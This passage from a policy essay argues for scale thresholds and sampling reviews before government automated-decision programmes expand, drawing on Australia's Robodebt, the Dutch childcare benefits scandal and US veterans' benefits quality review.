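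A threshold based on the total therefore needs a separate test for the worst harm that one wrong decision could do to one person. The legal scholar Mashaw (1980) explains in *How Much of What Quality?* why adding up money is not enough. In the American disability benefits system he considered, an average claim was worth about US$30,000 and the agency spent less than US$500 deciding it. On those figures, making decisions 1 per cent more accurate would be worth US$300 a claim, which would justify a 60 per cent increase in administrative spending.

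But Mashaw found this calculation troubling because US$30,000 is the same amount of money whether the government or the claimant holds it. The harm from an error depends on how much more good the money does in one place than the other. Wrongly refusing a severely disabled claimant does great harm, while a mistake about a borderline claimant does little, since the case could reasonably have gone either way. Mashaw concluded that reviewers should concentrate on clear errors. Many Robodebts were clear errors, demanding thousands of dollars from people who owed nothing.

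The formula's other weakness is that it relies on the agency's own numbers, and the Australian department said it had not modelled its errors. A sensible rule would assign a high error rate to any method the agency had not tested, whereas Canada's questionnaire treats unknown answers in the opposite way.

### What should count as a warning sign

Warning signs are most useful for deciding when to examine a programme again. Robodebt showed several, including the sudden jump in volume in September 2016. The government also widened the programme twice in mid-year budget updates, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. It added two years of income data in 2015, then another three in the 2016–17 update, when the online system was already running. Each extension was a programme-level decision, and by the time of the second, the department had the results of its pilot and of 100,000 manual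 reviews.

Non-response is a good warning sign because agencies can measure it early and can't easily explain it away. A pilot with 60 per cent non-response should have blocked the rollout, however much the debts were worth.

Overturned decisions are harder to use. Australian tribunal members mostly rejected averaging, but in only a few hundred cases, and the department could keep others out of the count by correcting a debt before a hearing. A fair count would include every debt that the agency reduced or cancelled after a complaint. In the Netherlands, the courts mostly upheld all-or-nothing recovery, and the CAF 11 parents waited a long time for answers to their objections. Long delays should also count as a warning, or an agency could avoid overturned decisions by leaving objections undecided.

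Some of the earliest signs come from outside government. According to Economic Justice Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the Royal Commission recognised that specialist social security legal services can help prevent another Robodebt. A lawyer who sees the same miscalculation in ten clients' debts can notice a pattern that tribunal members might miss if each hears only one of the cases. A threshold could require an agency to respond within a fixed time when a recognised legal service reports such a pattern.

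### Ten files or 43 years

At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed about 43 years to review Robodebt's first 866,857 cases. Requiring individual review therefore means requiring a much smaller programme.

Finding a common fault takes far less work. If 60 per cent of cases are flawed, the chance that ten randomly chosen files are all sound is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. So ten careful checks would almost certainly have found at least one flawed debt, although the 60 per cent is only an estimate. The table shows how the chance of missing a fault depends on how common it is.

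| Share of cases with the fault | Chance of missing it in 10 files | In 100 files | In 300 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 20% | 11% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 10% | 35% | Under 0.01% | Almost none |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

For a large programme, these chances barely depend on its total size. A sample of 300 is about as informative for 50,000 cases as for 5 million, so the check takes less work per case as the programme grows. At the old pace, officers could have reviewed 300 files in less than a week.

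The calculation assumes that the reviewers choose files at random and can recognise an error. To recognise one in Robodebt, they would have had to compare the averaged figures with payroll records. They would also have to look for a cause. One wrong debt in ten might be a typing mistake, but if the debt is wrong because the person worked for only half the year, everyone else who did so is likely to have the same problem.

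Systematic errors are therefore a reason to review a programme before expanding it. The fault is already present at 1,000 cases, and officials can correct it before it reaches another 400,000 people.

Citron also proposes running made-up cases through the software. Independent policy experts would write the cases, including unusual ones, and work out the right answers in advance. The agency would run them before launch, during implementation and whenever the policy changed. A single made-up case, of a student who worked only in the holidays, would have exposed the fault in averaging without anyone opening a real file. The tests can also cover situations too rare to turn up in a sample.

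### Where a sample is not enough

A sample of 300 cases would probably miss a fault that affects one case in 1,000, but in a programme the size of Robodebt that fault would affect about 870 cases. The agency can wait for complaints if each person affected loses A$20, but not if each loses a home, so decisions with very severe consequences still need individual review.

Checking a sample of files would not have been enough in CAF 11. If 20 per cent of the parents were blameless, ten random files would have had roughly a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Finding one would have shown that it was wrong to stop everyone's benefits, but not which of the other parents were blameless. Someone had to examine each family's case before its payments stopped. Australian officers at their old pace could have reviewed 302 files in under a week, so the usual objection that there are too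 many cases to review hardly applies. A fair individual review would also have needed a more lenient rule than all-or-nothing recovery.

Sampling can also become an empty routine. The best evidence comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over benefits for US veterans. For years a team of lawyers reviewed a random 5 to 10 per cent of the board's draft decisions and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this random selection as a natural experiment, with data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Ames, a former head of the review office, wrote a related article with Handan-Nader and colleagues, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*. It reports that the decisions selected for review fared no better than the rest, and concludes that the board used the programme to give Congress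 and other overseers an appearance of accuracy.

This is a serious warning against relying on an agency's own quality checks. It is weaker evidence against testing a rule before expanding its use. The veterans' lawyers were correcting individual drafts by different judges, so the study did not test whether a sample can expose a single fault shared by many decisions.

Poor design can also ruin a sample. *Veterans' Benefits* (1989), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, examined how the Department of Veterans Affairs measured errors in benefit claims. It found that regional offices had not chosen the files at random and had let the staff who decided the claims check them for errors. The central office had not properly verified the error rates that the regions reported. A threshold that required only "a sample" would allow all three failures.

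ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a recommendation by the federal body that advises American agencies on procedure, suggests combining random samples with targeted checks and review by colleagues. It also advises agencies to report recurring problems to policymakers and to assess periodically whether the checks achieve their purpose. In the Dutch case, reviewers could have examined the 50 largest repayment demands to see what each parent had done wrong. That would have shown how disproportionate the demands were much faster than a random sample of all claims.

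### Objections to a scale threshold

Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since a programme with 9,900 people can do almost as much harm as one with 10,100. Mashaw considered a similar objection to deciding disability claims with a grid, under which someone aged 45 might qualify and someone aged 44 might not. He thought the objection might not deserve too much weight if the line ran through cases that could reasonably go either way. The same reasoning supports a scale threshold if crossing it has a modest consequence, such as a week of sampling, and if very severe decisions have their own safeguard at any scale. A threshold would be much harder to defend if an officer had to check every file in programmes above it and nobody had to check anything in programmes below it.

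A clear threshold also gives agencies a reason to stay under it. An agency could divide one programme into ten, launch it region by region or give each phase a new name. The Australian government renamed Robodebt's online phase twice, and the Dutch authority investigated childcare providers one at a time, though neither appears to have been trying to avoid a limit. The best answer is to count everyone affected by the same rule over a set period, whatever the programme is called. Under that method, all-or-nothing recovery would have counted as one large programme. Officials could still argue that a small change had created a new rule, so someone outside the agency would need the power to combine the counts.

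Cost is a weak objection to checking a sample of debts. A few hundred careful checks would cost little compared with the A$1.1 billion the scheme was expected to raise from its first three years of data. The later inquiry alone had a budget of about A$30 million, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Cost is a strong objection to individual review, because reviewing hundreds of thousands of small debts could cost more than the debts were worth. In that case, the agency should usually leave doubtful debts alone, as the department had done for years with most discrepancies.

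Delay should be treated differently for payments and for debts. Mashaw compares delay to compound interest, because each extra week without a benefit does more harm than the last. The American disability agency he studied therefore reviewed decisions only after they had taken effect, even though earlier review would have been more effective. A pension increase should likewise go out on time, with the sample checked at the same time. For a debt, delay mostly favours the recipient, who keeps the money while officials check. The government loses little by waiting a month to collect a five-year-old debt. Under the Dutch risk model, delay instead harmed new applicants, who received nothing while they waited to be checked.

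The most serious objection is that people with authority approved the harmful decisions in both countries. Australian ministers approved Robodebt on the basis of a misleading proposal, and the head of the Dutch tax authority accepted an approach that he knew would affect innocent parents. Requiring one more signature would not have changed either outcome. The Australian government has since implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process and on dealings with the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which considers them sufficient to prevent the same type of corrupt conduct. These changes would do less to stop an honest official from using a method without testing it, or a minister from knowingly accepting the risk.

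### What a threshold would have to specify

The answer to that last objection depends on the details of the approval. A workable threshold has to settle four things.

How large a programme looks depends on the unit counted. Carney reports that Robodebt produced 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, with A$1.751 billion to refund or write off, or about A$2,200 per debt but A$3,300 per person. The Federal Court of Australia used a figure of 433,000 people, and the government counted more than a million reviews. The most useful unit for a threshold is the number of different people exposed to one rule over 12 months, whether software or officials apply it. The agency should add up all the money it demands from each person, so that splitting a debt by year does not make it look smaller.

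**The evidence shown to the decision-maker.** The decision-maker should see the results of a random sample that staff from outside the programme have checked against original records, the share of people who did not respond, the largest demands, and all legal advice on the method, including advice that officials disagree with. For Robodebt, the legal advice and the payroll records would have been decisive. For all-or-nothing recovery, the largest demands would have mattered more, since the court rulings favoured the tax authority. A minister who had seen that a family could owe €10,000 because of a missing €500 could still have approved the rule, but could not later have claimed not to know.

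The person who reviews the evidence must be able to halt new decisions, suspend collection and order the agency to correct earlier cases. They should not work for a unit that has to meet a savings target, as the Dutch tax authority had to with its extra checks. Officials can delay a difficult decision, as they did with the draft Clayton Utz advice, and a programme that runs until someone stops it will continue in the meantime. If its authority to expand expired unless someone renewed it, such a delay would stop the expansion.

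Australian laws usually give software permission without an end date. *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism* (Jobberns and Guihot, 2024) examined 35 federal laws that let computers make decisions and found that parliament passed most of the provisions with little or no debate. The social security provision allows computer programs for "any purposes" for which the head of the department may make decisions. It sets no limit on scale and requires no later review. Jobberns and Guihot call for more debate beforehand and audits afterwards. A threshold could connect the two by requiring new approval every 12 months, or earlier if the programme grows tenfold, reaches a new group of people or shows one of the warning signs.

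Under a tenfold limit, Robodebt would have needed a new review before the department moved from a pilot of about 2,600 people to 100,000 manual cases in July 2015. It would have needed another in September 2016, when online notices went from about 1,000 in total to 20,000 a week. The Dutch authority would have had to justify all-or-nothing recovery every year from 2009, and whoever signed the justification would have been shown the largest debts.
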